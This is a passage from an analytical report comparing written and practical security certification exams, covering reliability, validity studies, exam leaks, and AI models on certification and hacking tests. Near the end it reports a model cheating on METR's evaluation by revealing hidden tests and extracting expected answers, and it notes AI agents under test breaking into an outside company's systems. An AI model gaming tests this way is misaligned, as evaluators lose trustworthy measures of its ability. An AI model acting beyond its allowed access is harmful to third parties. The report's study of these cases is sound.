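The earlier comparison of 75 questions with six target machines uses the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910. It gives the reliability of a test with k tasks as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of each task. For illustration, the table assumes r = 0.15 for a practical task and r = 0.04 for a multiple-choice question.

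| Exam | Assumed reliability of one task | Reliability of the exam |
|---|---|---|
| 4 practical tasks | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 10 practical tasks | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 23 practical tasks | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 100 written questions | 0.04 | 0.81 |

Four practical tasks are not enough, and even ten leave a good deal to luck.

The Canadian exams provide a rough check on the assumptions. Their 20 clinical cases had a reliability of 0.77, which implies about 0.14 for a single case, very close to the assumed value. The multiple-choice section reached 0.91 with about 450 questions, which implies only about 0.02 for one question. At that value, 100 questions would have a reliability of 0.69, and an exam would need nearly 180 to reach 0.80. At the pace of the British family doctors' paper, 180 questions take just under three hours. The 24 clinical cases needed for the same reliability would take two to four hours,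 at five or ten minutes each. So in medicine a practical exam need not take candidates much longer than a written one. Its extra cost is mostly for actors, examiners and rooms.

Hacking exams can't add tasks as easily, because a single target machine takes hours. With six machines, as in the OSCP, the formula gives a reliability of 0.51 if r is 0.15. A task that lasts several hours should provide more information about a candidate than a ten-minute consultation, so the true reliability may be closer to the 0.72 in the earlier comparison, which assumed r = 0.30.

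The difference matters to candidates near the pass mark. If half of all candidates pass and scores follow a bell curve, a reliability of 0.51 means that about two-thirds of those who pass would pass again on a different set of six machines. The proportion rises to about three-quarters with a reliability of 0.72, and to about four-fifths with the written exam's 0.81. Retakes add to the problem, because a candidate with a one-in-three chance of passing on any set of machines has about a 70% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, even if she learns nothing in between. The certificate does not show employers how many attempts she made.

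An unreliable score can still be useful for studying large groups. The Canadian communication score was based on three or four cases and had a reliability of 0.41, yet it predicted later outcomes better than any other score in the clinical exam. Chance errors average out across thousands of doctors, so a regulator or researcher can learn a lot from a test that is unfair to many individuals. A certification body needs a more reliable score because it makes a decision about each person, and for that purpose Tamblyn and colleagues recommended 10 to 14 communication cases.

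A hacking exam could follow the same advice by replacing six machines with 20 or more tasks of about an hour, each on a different kind of fault. It could also score more steps on each machine, but these would add less than separate tasks if a candidate who can't get into the machine loses every later step. But real attackers spend days connecting one small weakness to another, and an exam of only one-hour tasks would not test that.

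## What studies of security workers and their employers show

No published study appears to link the CISSP or the OSCP to later job performance, either by comparing holders with non-holders or high scorers with low scorers. Searches of US military research reports, psychology and security education journals, university theses, and the publications of ISC2 and OffSec found none. British and Canadian regulators keep records that let researchers compare doctors' exam marks with later sanctions and complaints, but nobody keeps such records for computer security.

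Other researchers who asked similar questions also found little evidence. Starland (2014), in *Analysis of Management vs. Technical Personnel Perceptions*, searched for scholarly work on whether the Defense Department's required certification training was effective and found none. Dawson and Thomson (2018), in *The Future Cybersecurity Workforce*, noted a "paucity of quantitative assessment" of the aptitudes that security professionals need. Unpublished data may exist, since ISC2 has an ability estimate for everyone who takes its exam and large employers have years of staff ratings.

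If exam scores correlated with supervisors' ratings at 0.30, a study of about 85 people would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the correlation. The study would have to include people who failed the exam, because leaving them out would narrow the range of scores and weaken the correlation. Showing which exam predicts performance better would take many more people. If the true correlations were 0.40 and 0.33, as in the meta-analyses, a researcher comparing separate groups of CISSP and OSCP candidates would need about 2,400 people in each for the same chance of detecting the difference.

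### A knowledge test for military recruits

The best substitute for such a study is the US military's research on its Cyber Test, a multiple-choice test of computer knowledge for people who want to enlist. The questions cover networks, computer operations, security and programming. An expert panel recommended a test of this kind in 2006, and the Air Force led the work. *Development of a Cyber/Information Technology Knowledge Test* (Trippe, Moriarty and colleagues, 2014) describes how the researchers interviewed 72 military specialists to find out what a newcomer needs to know, tried out 206 questions on 684 airmen and sailors, and dropped many of the weak ones.

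The researchers gave the test to students starting six Air Force courses and two Navy courses, then compared the scores of 1,127 students with their final grades. The table shows the average correlations for the Cyber Test and three other tests.

| Test | Observed correlation with final grade | Corrected for range restriction |
|---|---|---|
| General entrance score (verbal and maths) | 0.41 | 0.73 |
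| Cyber Test | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Reasoning with figures | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Electronics knowledge | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The correction for range restriction is better justified here than in most of the hiring studies, because the military had used the entrance test to choose these students and knew how much applicants' scores varied. The observed figures are still safer for judging how well the test ranks students already admitted to a course.

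The Cyber Test predicted grades better than the older electronics test but slightly less well than the general entrance score. Adding it to the entrance score raised the observed correlation with grades by only 0.05, and by 0.02 after correction. In the course for network intelligence analysts, its correlation with grades was 0.15, which could easily be due to chance with 79 students.

Training grades are also easy for a written test to predict. If the courses graded students mostly on written tests, as military technical schools did in the 1980s, part of the correlation arises because both measures are written tests. Trippe and colleagues write that knowledge tests of this kind are not meant to certify skill. They treat the tests as an indirect measure of interest, because a teenager who builds computers at home will pick up the vocabulary. Most people who take the CISSP have years of paid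 work experience, so interest probably explains less of the difference between their scores.

*Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* (2022) describes a three-hour paper test for conscripts who might become cyber soldiers in Sweden's armed forces. The test had 36 questions on computer knowledge and 38 on abilities such as reasoning and spotting errors in code. Of the 62 candidates who took it, 27 finished the training a year later. Their course scores correlated at 0.61 with the ability part and only 0.12 with the knowledge part.

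With 27 people, the 95% interval for the knowledge part runs from about −0.27 to 0.48. That includes the American figure of 0.37, so the two studies don't clearly disagree. The Swedish researchers also point out that academic courses depend heavily on general intelligence. They add that the knowledge part might better predict supervisors' ratings or results in cyber exercises, but they had data on neither.

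The Swedish candidates also took a practical cyber test during selection, but the researchers left it out of the article. Comparing how well the practical and written scores predicted the same course results would have addressed the certification dispute more directly than anything else in this literature. Publishing that comparison for later groups of conscripts would be informative and take little extra work.

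### Ratings by classmates and supervisors

*Validation of the Information/Communications Technology Literacy Test* (Trippe, Jose and colleagues, 2016) is a US Army study of the same Cyber Test under an earlier name. The researchers gave the test to 1,805 soldiers in their first week of training as information systems operators and to 314 training to run network equipment. Near the end of the course, they went beyond grades by having about three randomly assigned classmates rate each soldier on tasks such as setting up a network and troubleshooting.

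| Outcome | Information systems operators | Network equipment operators |
|---|---|---|
| Final course grade | 0.41 (524 soldiers) | 0.46 (159 soldiers) |
| Classmates' ratings | 0.33 (1,080 soldiers) | 0.15 (168 soldiers) |
| Graduating without failing a part | 0.16 (1,435 soldiers) | 0.08 (228 soldiers) |

The correlation of 0.33 with classmates' ratings is close to the 0.31 that Sackett and colleagues reported for job knowledge tests that suit the job. The ratings had a reliability of 0.53, and the usual correction for this would raise the correlation to about 0.45. The correlation of 0.15 for network equipment operators was not statistically significant, but its 95% interval reaches 0.29, so the test may work for them too.

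However, the soldiers were rating classmates on work in training, not supervisors rating employees on the job, and they may have known who was getting good marks. The ratings are still an improvement on grades because they cover practical tasks and come from people who watched the work.

Information systems operators who scored as well on the test as the top fifth of Army applicants had an average final grade of 86%, compared with 74% for those who scored like the bottom fifth. About 90% of the soldiers in the top two score groups graduated without failing, compared with 70% in the bottom group. Soldiers with higher scores were slightly less inclined to re-enlist, with correlations of −0.15 and −0.19 in the two jobs. Employers who select on technical knowledge may therefore find it harder to keep the people they choose.

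There is less evidence from people already working in security, and it conflicts. The Swedish article summarises a study of 139 security workers whose supervisors rated their performance. The strongest predictors of the ratings were a wish to learn new things (0.32), conscientiousness (0.30) and problem-solving ability (0.29). Technical knowledge had no significant link to the ratings, so its correlation must have been below about 0.17, the threshold for significance in a sample of this size.

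Uhl, Burbelo and colleagues (2020), in *Predictors of Cyber Performance*, reached the opposite conclusion about knowledge. They found that knowledge of the field was one of the two strongest predictors of supervisors' ratings in military cyber operations. The other was an interest in physical activities, an odd result that needs replicating before anyone relies on it. The work was a conference poster whose two-sentence abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the correlations, so it is weaker evidence than the study of 139 workers.

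Differences between the jobs might explain the conflict. The 139 workers held various security roles, and a single measure of technical knowledge cannot suit all of those roles equally well. People in military cyber operations do more similar work, so a test of their field is more likely to match it. Dye and colleagues likewise found that knowledge tests predict performance better when they suit the job.

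Knowledge may matter less than either exam format implies. *Investigating Cyber Performance*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, tested incident responders, the people who deal with break-ins. Two measures of attention, the ability to switch it and to direct it in space, accounted for 53% to 60% of the variation in their performance scores. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.73 to 0.77, far above what selection tests usually achieve, and results this strong often shrink in repeat studies. Neither the CISSP nor the OSCP is designed to measure attention, although the OSCP's day of timed hacking probably demands a good deal of it.

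### Keeping a written test current

The Army now uses the Cyber Test to select people. *Cyber Selection Test Research Effort for U.S. Army New Accessions* (Canali, Wind and Willford, 2017) reports a minimum score of 60 for two cyber jobs, about one standard deviation above the average for young Americans. The paper also lists drawbacks of knowledge tests. Their content goes out of date quickly, which makes them cost more to maintain, and questions are more likely to leak the longer they are in use. The test might also miss promising people who have had little contact with computers. The Army was developing two alternatives that measure general abilities instead.

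Maintaining a written exam takes a lot of work. Koch, Trippe and colleagues (2018), in *Cyber Test Development*, describe adding 242 trial questions, ten per person, to the tests of more than 86,000 applicants between 2016 and 2018. They also asked specialists which topics would soon be obsolete and wrote another 215 questions. The purpose was to move the test to an adaptive format like the CISSP's, which needs a large stock of questions. Written exams are cheap per candidate, but much of their cost is in the questions, and a certification body with few candidates cannot spread that cost as widely as the military or ISC2. A practical exam also needs new machines as software changes, so obsolescence alone doesn't favour either format.

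### What staff thought of compulsory certificates

Starland studied people required to get certificates under the Defense Department's Directive 8570. He interviewed 15 technical staff and 15 managers at one department facility on the US west coast about their certification training. His questions covered the quality of their work, their skills, their motivation and how much they remembered. The table gives some of his percentages as numbers of people.

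| What people said | Technical staff (of 15) | Managers (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme taught general concepts or a common language | 15 | 13 |
| It had to do more to produce a qualified workforce | 15 | 11 |
| They trained because they had to | 12 | 12 |
| The instructor taught to the test | 12 | 3 |
| The training did not improve their work because they already had the knowledge | 6 | 9 |

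Most technical staff and most managers said the training had not improved the quality of their work. The main exceptions were the few with no background in security, who found it helpful. Eight technical staff and nine managers wanted more hands-on training.

These are the opinions of 30 people at one site, and nobody measured their work before or after the training. The interviews were open-ended, so the counts include only the people who raised a point, and others may have agreed without saying so. The criticism is still notable, particularly among the technical staff, 12 of whom thought the training fell short of improving their knowledge and skills.

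The interviews are even weaker evidence about the exams. Half of the 30 people interviewed said they already knew the material, which is a complaint about the course, not the exam. A more relevant complaint was that the content was too general and had little to do with people's duties. Fourteen managers and ten technical staff wanted the certificate categories to fit Defense Department jobs more closely. If they were right about the mismatch, the written exams probably predicted performance less well than they could have.

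The 8140 rules that replaced the directive give certificates a smaller role. A slide in *Forging the Future* (2026), from the military communications and electronics association AFCEA, lists certificates under "demonstration of knowledge", with capability demonstrated through on-the-job qualification.

### How common practical tests are

The NICE working group's green paper, a discussion document, comes closest to counting the exam formats. Morris and colleagues wrote it in 2023 and published it in March 2024. They took 339 certificates from a well-known online chart of security credentials, sorted them by level using their own judgement, and noted whether each exam required candidates to perform tasks. They reported that less than 10% did. Of the 25 certificates in the collection that the Defense Department had approved under Directive 8570, only four used performance-based questions.

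The paper's figures are inconsistent. It lists 105 beginner, 171 intermediate and 44 expert certificates, which add up to 320, not 339. In one place, it reports that about 5% of expert certificates have performance-based assessment, and in another that 31% have performance-based questions. For beginner certificates, the two figures are about 4% and 13.3%.

Part of the confusion seems to come from dividing by different totals. Fourteen beginner certificates had performance-based questions, which is 13.3% of the 105 beginner certificates but about 4% of all 339. However, if the smaller percentages for all three levels are shares of all 339, they add up to 18%, which contradicts the headline figure of less than 10%. The working group may also have counted only exams that were mostly practical in one place and any exam with a practical question in the other.

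About 14 of the 44 expert certificates (31%) had a practical part, as did 14 beginner ones. The paper gives about 9% for the intermediate level, which means 15 certificates if it is a share of that level and about 31 if it is a share of the whole collection. The total is then between 43 and 59, or roughly 13% to 18% of all the certificates, so most had no practical part when the group counted.

The count is a poor guide to how many people have passed a practical exam, because it gives a little-known certificate the same weight as the CISSP. The working group also saw a trend towards performance-based questions, particularly at the expert level, and noted that CompTIA was adding them at every level.

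Colleges seem to use practical work more than certification bodies do. Morris and colleagues surveyed staff at colleges that the US government recognises for cybersecurity education and received 74 responses. More than half said they required students to complete assessed simulated tasks in over 50% of their teaching. The respondents volunteered, and people who care about hands-on teaching were probably more likely to reply. Most of their exercises were home-made, so employers cannot easily compare graduates of different colleges, whereas everyone who holds the same certificate has met the same exam standard.

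Employers mostly do not test practical skill themselves. The working group asked 60 alumni of one college, working in 22 industries, whether their organisation used hands-on tests in its normal interviews, and 76% said no. A random sample of 60 employers would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, but these respondents were volunteers from a single college. They also held nearly 60 different job titles, so some may not have known how their organisation hires for technical posts.

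The remaining 23%, about 14 people, all agreed that hands-on tests had been effective in finding qualified employees. However, they could not know how many good applicants they had rejected for freezing during the test. The survey also did not define "hands-on", which Morris and colleagues note could cover a whiteboard problem, a few commands or a take-home assignment.

Employers can buy tests instead of writing their own. The green paper mentions nine ready-made assessments from SANS, in subjects such as penetration testing and digital forensics, and compares this sort of test to a small certificate. A company that buys one still has to trust the seller's claim that the test works.

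### Preference and pay are not performance

Recruiters like certificates partly because they are quick to check. Morris and colleagues describe recruiters filtering applications by certificate and giving priority to people who hold relevant ones. They list CompTIA, ISC2 and SANS as brands that can carry more weight with employers, and say that certificates on the Defense Department's list can help with contracts. These preferences reflect reputation and contract rules, which don't show that certificate holders do better work.

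Certificates do less well when researchers ask employers to rank what they value. Starland cites two surveys, from 2002 and 2010, in which employers in information technology preferred experience to degrees and degrees to certificates. In a master's dissertation, Cobb (2016) found that heads of security highly valued communication and other soft skills compared with technical knowledge, degrees or certificates. These results are old and describe stated preferences. An employer may say that experience matters most and still use certificates to narrow a large pool of applicants.

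Several of the best-known regular surveys come from organisations that gain when certificates look valuable. ISC2 sells certificates, SANS sells training and has its own certification arm, and Fortinet runs a certification programme for the network security equipment it makes. Their surveys can be accurate about what managers say, but these organisations choose the questions and headlines. The surveys are still useful for judging which certificate will help someone get an interview.

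Eleven of Starland's 15 managers said they valued certificates because the training showed potential customers that the workforce was qualified. If a contract requires certified staff, certificates help the company earn money, so an employer can sensibly pay certified workers more even if they work no better than anyone else.

Pay comparisons can also mislead because people who hold a certificate differ in other ways from people who don't. Suppose experienced security staff earn $130,000 and junior staff earn $90,000, whether or not they are certified. If all the CISSP holders are experienced and only half of the other staff are, the holders earn $130,000 on average and the others $110,000. A survey would show a $20,000 premium for certification even though the certificate raised no one's salary.

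A simple comparison of pay between CISSP and OSCP holders would almost certainly be distorted, because the CISSP requires five years' work and the OSCP has no such requirement. The OSCP also leads to penetration testing jobs, while many CISSP holders manage teams or budgets. A pay gap between the two groups would mostly reflect seniority and job type, and would not show whether a written or a practical exam had picked better workers. A fairer comparison would follow people in the same job with the same experience, some of whom went on to pass one of the exams, and look at their pay before and after. Even that would measure what employers will pay for the certificate, not how well its holders do their jobs.

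## Leaked answers, cheating and rehearsal in both kinds of exam

Researchers who tested soldiers, doctors and military recruits could mostly assume that people had earned their own scores. A certification body can't assume this, because its certificate is worth money even to people who lack the skill, and others are willing to sell them the answers. The publicised cases involve both written and practical exams, and we can learn a lot from them about how leaks happen but little about how often.

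### The trade in copied questions

Candidates can memorise some of the questions in a written exam and write them down afterwards. The result is known as a *brain dump*. Sellers collect dumps from many candidates, add answers and sell the set. Certification bodies make candidates promise not to disclose the exam content, but they still have to find out who broke the promise.

One defence is to use only a small part of a large pool of questions in each exam. The table shows the effect with invented figures. Fifty people each remember 20 random questions, and a buyer memorises the full dump of what they remembered. Without it, she would answer half of the exam questions correctly.

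| Questions in the pool | Share of the pool leaked | Buyer's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 87% | 94% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 55% |

A large pool only slows the leak. If 500 people copied questions instead of 50, they would expose 63% of even the largest pool.

The CISSP uses adaptive selection, in which software matches questions to each candidate's ability. This makes one candidate's notes less useful to the next. A candidate who has bought leaked questions and answers them correctly soon gets harder ones, which may not be in the set she bought. But matching questions to ability can also lead the software to reuse a small group of questions, which are then exposed first. Test designers therefore limit how often it can pick any one question.

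The certification body also has to replace exposed questions. A hard question that weak candidates suddenly start getting right has probably leaked. New questions also help to identify cheats, because nobody can have bought the answers yet. A candidate who does very well on old questions and badly on new ones of similar difficulty has probably seen the old ones. The 25 unscored questions in a CISSP exam could be used this way, but chance alone typically moves a score on so few questions by up to ten percentage points.

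Supervision is meant to stop candidates from looking at unauthorised material, but a supervisor cannot see answers that a candidate has memorised. Under Microsoft's *Exam and assessment lab security policy*, candidates may not look at such material even during a break, and Microsoft revokes the exam of anyone the supervisor sees doing so.

### The OSCP solutions published in 2019

In January 2019, someone annoyed by what they called widespread cheating in the OSCP exam started publishing solutions to its machines, according to a CSO Online report reposted in G5 Cyber Security's *OSCP cheating allegations a reminder to verify hacking skills when hiring*. The leaker claimed that people were buying walkthroughs, step-by-step instructions for breaking into a particular machine, and that remote supervision did not stop them. The leaker also said that OffSec had ignored several warnings.

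OffSec replied on 31 January in *Cheating Attempts and the OSCP* (2019). It had removed the leaked machines from the exam without disrupting candidates, and it added others in the following days. It called this standard procedure, because such leaks "happen from time to time". It also said it normally does no more than acknowledge reports of cheating, to protect the privacy of the people accused, which may be why the critic felt ignored.

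Some of OffSec's defences depend on letting cheats carry on for a while. It sometimes leaves a group that sells walkthroughs alone, because knowing what is on sale makes the buyers easier to catch. When it changes a machine, it tries to keep the appearance the same, so that cheats follow instructions that no longer work. It also checks reports for signs of cheating, and when it catches somebody, it searches past exams for others who used the same method. OffSec revokes all of a cheat's certificates, bans them from ever buying from it again, and sometimes takes legal action.

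The weakness of this approach is that people OffSec does not catch can keep buying the walkthroughs. OffSec admitted that a cheat occasionally gets a certificate. Its post was partly meant to clear up how many people try to cheat, but OffSec gave no number and said only that attempts had increased as the OSCP became popular. It also called its checks on reports highly effective but keeps them secret, so nobody outside can test the claim. OffSec's *Academic Policy* now treats any walkthrough of an exam machine as confidential and forbids candidates from using leaked ones.

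### CREST and the NCC Group files

CREST is a British non-profit body that accredits security testing companies and examines penetration testers. In August 2020, files about its exams appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. Many carried the branding of NCC Group, a Manchester security company and CREST member. Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data* reported that the files included CREST's multiple-choice questions with answers. One file mentioned a "clone of the app exam", apparently a copy of this practical exam that staff could book through a manager and practise on before taking the real one.

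CREST first said that most of the files were a member's internal training material and that the small amount of exam content was out of date. It still refreshed the two certifications concerned and appointed an independent investigator. The National Cyber Security Centre also became involved. CREST's chair, a director at NCC Group, withdrew from the investigation.

The inquiry took a year. Muncaster reports in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* that the investigator interviewed 22 people and reviewed about 400 files, 25 of which raised concern. Some of the 25 were brain dumps. CREST concluded that on two occasions between 2012 and 2014, some NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and their non-disclosure agreements. It held the company "vicariously responsible" as their employer and imposed new security and process requirements,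 which NCC Group accepted, but did not expel it. NCC Group (2021) stressed in its statement of 26 August that the investigator had found no evidence that the company knew of or condoned the breaches. PortSwigger's *Security consulting firm insists no student gained an unfair advantage* reports that nobody established who had uploaded the files.

CREST also found no anomalies suggesting that NCC Group candidates had benefited. This is weak reassurance, because the breaches were at least six years old when the files appeared, and good marks look much the same whether they come from good training or from practising on a copy of the exam. The investigator's report also stayed confidential, which helped earn the case a nomination for Most Epic Fail at the Pwnie Awards, a satirical industry prize (*The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Most Epic Fail*, 2021).

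The case also raises the question of how much rehearsal is fair. People learn penetration testing by practising on vulnerable machines, and an employer that builds a practice network for its staff is training them well. But if the network copies the exam, candidates can learn the route through those particular machines, and a pass is then weaker evidence of how they would do on a client's network. CREST's president, Ian Glover, accepted that members needed clearer guidance on which training practices were acceptable. The agreement candidates sign (CREST, 2024) now treats an exam's networks and applications as exam content, along with the questions and scoring criteria.

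### Why a leaked machine does more damage than a leaked question

If ten questions leaked from a pool of 2,000, someone who bought them would see an average of half a leaked question in a 100-question exam. Suppose OffSec had 30 standalone machines in rotation (an invented number) and somebody leaked walkthroughs for ten of them. Each exam uses three machines, so a candidate with the walkthroughs would know the way into one of hers on average, worth 20 of the 70 points she needs. She would have a 72% chance of getting at least one leaked machine. A leaked Active Directory set would be worse, because it is worth 40 points.

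A machine is also harder to replace than a written question. Examiners have to build it, check it for unintended ways in and judge how hard it is. They can try out a new written question on real candidates, who spend a minute on it, but an unscored machine would take candidates hours. In slides on its new practical exams, CREST (2024) promises a "significant reduction to development effort" for updated content, so the effort had evidently been a burden.

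OffSec added machines within days in 2019, which suggests that an examiner with spare machines can recover quickly. It also keeps several versions of some machines. A smaller certification body might have no spare machines or alternate versions. An examiner can lose weeks of work when a machine's solution is published, much more than when a single question is.

None of this shows which kind of exam has more cheating. A certification body that catches 50 cheats in a year may have caught half of 100 or 1% of 5,000. A body that looks harder will also catch more, so it may seem to have a bigger problem. To estimate the rate, researchers could retest a random sample of certificate holders on new questions or new machines and compare their results with those of honest candidates who took the exam equally long ago.

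### Chatbots during the exam

Candidates can cheat with a chatbot even if no answers have leaked. ITPro's *Offensive Security bans use of ChatGPT in cyber security certification exams* reported the OSCP's first chatbot ban, and OffSec now prohibits chatbots and large language models in all its exams except the OSEE, its exam in advanced exploit development. The ban also covers the time for writing the OSCP report. Candidates may still use software with AI features that do not work as an assistant, such as Notion's note organiser and Google's summaries above search results.

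OffSec gives three reasons for its ban on chatbots. A chatbot is similar to help from another person, candidates would rely on it instead of their own method, and typing exam details into it shares them with a third party. OffSec therefore treats chatbots as a possible leak as well as a source of answers.

The boundary will be hard to police. Google's summaries can answer a technical question directly, and a supervisor watching remotely might miss a chatbot on a second device. The rule also widens the gap between the exam and the job, as OffSec's ban on automated attack tools does. TCM Security, which also runs security certification exams, lets candidates use AI if they disclose how and the work demonstrates their own understanding (*AI Tools and Certification Exams*). An employer who wants to know what somebody can do unaided should prefer OffSec's rule, if it can be enforced, but an employer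 whose staff work with AI every day may learn more from TCM Security's.

### AI models that have already seen the answers

AI models can also see a test's questions before taking it, because developers train them on huge amounts of public text and code, which may include the test. This is called *contamination*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, examined contamination of a widely used coding test in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026).

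SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed, then writes its own fix, which hidden automated tests check. The benchmark is therefore closer to a practical exam than a written one. Because the projects are public, the original human fixes are also public.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to find out what they had memorized. For each problem, GPT-5 had the description, the original repair and the tests, and up to 15 turns to question a model. All three models could reproduce the original repair or word-for-word details of the description for some problems. Because GPT-5 could have given away the answers, another model checked the strongest examples for this, and people reviewed the ones OpenAI published.

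This is good evidence that all three models had seen part of the test, but OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how many problems each had seen or how much this raised its score.

Memory was especially useful because some of the tests were faulty. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the flawed tests rejected correct repairs for lacking a detail that the problem description never mentioned. One test required a parameter with a particular name, and GPT-5.2 recalled from its training that a later version of the software had added it. An engineer who didn't know about the parameter would probably have failed.

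OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. After a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. AI test makers therefore face much the same difficulty as OffSec and CREST, since new practical tasks are expensive to build and hard to get right.

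### AI models that cheat during the test

A model can also cheat on a task it has never seen. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and reported on 26 June that its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

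METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this figure depended almost entirely on how METR scored the model's cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
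| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, much as OffSec gives a candidate no points for a machine on which they used a forbidden tool. But the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting the cheating attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out removes several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied partly on OpenAI's other test results to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR said the review did not change its conclusions.

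A certification body can avoid this difficulty by disqualifying a candidate who cheats, since it does not need to know how well she would have done honestly. An AI evaluator still needs to estimate what the model can do, and the cheating is itself a risk. In July 2026, for example, AI agents under test broke into an outside company's systems (PentesterLab, 2026).

Evaluators can record everything a model does during a test and count the cheating they find, which few certification bodies could do with people. The count leaves out any cheating they miss, and METR warns that the rate of cheating can change with the wording of the instructions.

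## AI systems measured on certification questions and on hacking tasks

As of October 2026, limited searches found no published record of an AI model taking the actual CISSP or OSCP exam, although someone may have tried it privately. Such a test would need the certification bodies' cooperation, because ISC2 examines people at test centres and OffSec bans chatbots. The nearest thing to a CISSP attempt is in *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), whose benchmarks include practice questions from the assessment tests in CISSP study material. Those questions are fixed, while the real exam adapts to each candidate, so a model's score is only a rough guide to whether it could pass.

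Other researchers have tested models on questions copied from exams for other certificates, or on hacking tasks like those in practical exams. Only the oldest study described here tested the same model on both.

### ChatGPT on Cisco questions and hacking tasks

Tann, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Capture-The-Flag Challenges and Certification Questions*, gave ChatGPT 238 questions from five exams by Cisco, the network equipment maker. The exams ranged from the entry-level CCNA to the expert-level CCIE. The questions came from a public website, so ChatGPT may have seen some of them in training. The paper reports scores by type of question, which add up to these totals:

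| Cisco exam | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| CCNA (associate) | 55 | 62% |
| CCNP SENSS (professional) | 58 | 57% |
| CCNP SISAS (professional) | 24 | 42% |
| CCNP THR (professional) | 38 | 61% |
| CCIE (expert) | 63 | 73% |
| All five | 238 | 61% |

ChatGPT did best on the CCIE, the exam that people find hardest, partly because that set had no questions with several correct answers. It got 46% of such questions right in the other sets, compared with 66% of single-answer questions. On single-answer questions alone, it scored 73% on the CCIE and 68% on the CCNA. It also did better on questions that tested recall of facts (73%) than on those that required reasoning from a concept (56%).

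The same researchers then tested ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing on seven capture-the-flag tasks in fields including web security, cryptography and forensics. ChatGPT solved six, Bard two and Bing one. The researchers reported exam scores only for ChatGPT.

If the pass mark were 80%, ChatGPT would have failed all five written exams, yet it solved nearly all the practical tasks. However, a person typed in the questions, ran the commands that ChatGPT suggested and pasted back the output, so the results measure the chatbot and its guide together. In one task that Tann and colleagues describe in detail, the person's first question already named a suitable tool. There were also only seven tasks, and the 95% interval for ChatGPT's success rate runs from 42% to nearly 100%. Refusals affected the scores too, since Bing declined the last step of one task on safety grounds.

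### People and models on the same 80 questions

In *CyberMetric*, Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2024) compared models with people on a written test. They had GPT-3.5 write questions from standards, research papers and books, and kept 10,000 after checking them. Thirty volunteers answered 80 of these questions from memory, and 25 models answered the same 80.

GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo each got 77 right (96%). The best person got 71 (89%). That person had a PhD, more than ten years' experience and both the CISSP and the OSCP, among other certificates. The people's scores rose with experience:

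| Years of security experience | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 47% |
| 1 to 5 | 10 | 70% |
| 5 to 10 | 4 | 76% |
| More than 10 | 5 | 86% |

By these averages, which come from the individual scores in the paper, the written test separated veterans from beginners fairly well, though it did not measure how well any of them worked. The comparison with models is less fair, because the volunteers had not prepared, while a CISSP candidate has often studied for months. GPT-4, GPT-4o and a model from the French company Mistral also helped make the test by checking the answers, and people then reviewed the questions that these models disputed. On the 2,000-question version, GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral's Mixtral took the top three places. Any advantage from checking the answers should be smaller on the 80 questions that the volunteers answered, because experts checked all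 of those.

The choice of questions can greatly change a model's score. GPT-3.5 scored 90% on these 80 questions, many of which it had probably generated, but ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, scored 61% on the Cisco questions. That 29-point gap is larger than the difference between volunteers with no experience and those with one to five years.

Tihanyi and colleagues disqualified two more volunteers, who had no security experience but scored 88% and 84%. Both had used GPT-3.5, and 92% of their wrong answers matched its wrong answers. With a chatbot's help on the written test, they scored about as well as people with ten years in the field.

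### Certification questions in 2026

By mid-2024, the best models were passing sets of Cisco certification questions. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Knowledge with Cisco Certificates*, Keppler, Kunz and colleagues tested models on 100 questions from each of two exams, the CCNA and the core exam for Cisco's professional security certificate. They shuffled the answer options five times to see whether the order mattered. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o consistently reached 80%, which the researchers assumed to be the pass mark. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 passed the CCNA set in all five shuffles but the professional set in only one.

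Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026), in *CyberCertBench*, extended the test to more specialised certificates, including two concerned with the security of industrial equipment.

| Questions | What they test | Result against an 80% pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | General networking and security | Top models pass |
| Fortinet ICS/SCADA | Concepts in industrial security | Many top models pass |
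| ISA/IEC 62443 | The details of an industrial security standard | Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passes, with 81% |
| Fortinet NSE | Setting up one company's security products | None passes; the best score is 62.4% |

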